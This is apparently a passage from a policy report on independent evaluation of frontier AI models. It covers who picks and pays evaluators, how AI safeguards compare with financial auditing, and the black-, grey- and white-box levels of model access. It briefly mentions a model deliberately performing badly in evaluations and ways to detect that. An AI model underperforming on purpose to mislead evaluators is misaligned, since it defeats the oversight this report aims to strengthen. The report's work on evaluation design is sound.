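The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced. If it passes, it could weaken the one audit requirement already enacted, the Illinois law, which Rep. Trahan's office names among the state laws the bill is meant to override.

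Companies will hire auditors soonest under the White House accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled which controls the auditors should expect to find. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the accord endorses a system in which companies select and pay their own evaluators, and they compare this system to the issuer-pays model.

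### How AI evaluation compares with finance

The next table matches the main financial safeguards with their equivalents in AI evaluation.

| Safeguard in finance | Equivalent in AI evaluation | Status in December 2026 | Changes already enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checking | The evaluator tests or corroborates what the developer supplies | Voluntary | Illinois requires annual compliance audits from 2028 |
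| Second evaluator | Several organisations test the same model | Voluntary | None |
| Independent assignment | Someone other than the developer picks the evaluator | Absent | None |
| Central payment | A pooled fund pays the evaluator | Absent | None |
| Inspection of the checker | A regulator reviews samples of evaluators' work | Absent | California can investigate misconduct and remove auditors from its register from 2029 |
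| Disclosure of reliance | The evaluator lists unverified inputs and redactions | Voluntary | California auditors must report gaps in their evidence to the client from 2029 |

None of the six safeguards is legally required today. The three that AI evaluation lacks (assignment, central payment and inspection) also have the best evidence from other fields. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat included assignment and central payment, and studies of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors, found that inspection improved audits. California can investigate complaints, but this is a weak substitute for inspection because someone has to notice the bad work and report it.

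AI evaluation provides better second opinions than the rating agencies did. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both examined GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither depended on fees from OpenAI. But a false statement from OpenAI about the model's training could have misled both.

### Who could choose and pay evaluators instead?

Anthropic has said that evaluators' funding should come from a pooled fund or from government, and the Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among what the field still has to develop. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a fund might work. The law would require developers to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale. A fund administrator controlled by neither developers nor evaluators would then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick the replacement.

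Kalkar and colleagues base the plan on several existing institutions. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results. Listed companies must pay a fee that supports the PCAOB, which regulates auditors. The drug fees are the better precedent because they pay for the review itself, whereas listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

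A voluntary fund would offer less protection. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, through a trust whose initial funding was $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on the company to add more. AI developers could create a similar trust without a law, but it would protect evaluators from retaliation only until the money ran out.

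Under the proposal, evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The Gujarat experiment, by contrast, eventually paid auditors more for accurate readings. Kalkar and colleagues would reward accuracy indirectly, by having an oversight body review some evaluations and letting those reviews influence who got future work. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

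Brundage and colleagues similarly want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would have far fewer audits to review than the PCAOB does, so an inspector could examine all of METR's evaluation reports, for instance, instead of a sample.

However, the small size of the field makes independent assignment harder. If only three organisations can test a certain skill, and one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, the administrator can only choose the third. An administrator that controlled most of the work could also put pressure on evaluators, as developers can now. Mandel raised a similar objection to assigning rating agencies. Published rules for assigning work and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, and Kalkar and colleagues include both in their plan.

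### How much should evaluators see?

Even if a fund chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would still depend on what the developer let it see. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time, but doesn't define the word precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make such requirements clearer.

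| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The evaluator sends requests and reads the output, sometimes including the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | The evaluator also sees some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
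| AL3 (white-box) | The evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The level of access affects how easily an evaluator can detect rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000). An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

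White-box access could also replace some of developers' assurances with tests. METR had to ask Anthropic whether anyone had seen Claude Opus 4 perform badly on purpose. An evaluator able to fine-tune a model could do so briefly on similar tasks and check whether its score rose suspiciously fast.

Time also matters, because an evaluator with deep access for four days may learn less than one with ordinary access for a month. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations in Charnock and colleagues' classification last more than 20 working days.

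Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels correspond to three standards in the Code, which treats access as appropriate if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes". If they are right, a developer could satisfy the Code in some cases with black-box access and minimal information. The evaluator would then depend heavily on the developer's account.

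The access level AL3 describes what an evaluator receives. Even "comprehensive" information about training still comes from the developer and may be wrong, so the evaluator also has to verify it to reach a high assurance level.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees a model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture. An evaluator who studies the safeguards also learns how to get around them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Deeper access also takes time from staff who are busy preparing a release.

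Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. A developer can let evaluators analyse a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. It can give them temporary accounts, log everything they do, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Common standards and a dedicated contact person would reduce the work for staff. More advanced methods would let evaluators run computations on data they never see, but these methods are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

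These replies address the theft of a model better than they address what evaluators remember. No interface can make someone forget a training method, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and the threat of penalties. Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies often invite external assessments that no law requires, and argue from this that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. This is weak evidence for deeper access, since the companies accepted those assessments on terms they had negotiated themselves.

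The disagreement over confidentiality is largely about who decides what an evaluator needs. The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is reasonable, but a developer that decides alone what is necessary can withhold the records that would expose a problem. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list what it needs before testing begins and that an oversight body judge whether the request is proportionate. The developer could suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two could not agree. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets platforms propose alternatives when researchers request their data.

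The arbitrator would have to work quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a six-week dispute could outlast the evaluation. A developer could win most disputes by delaying, unless the release had to wait for the decision.
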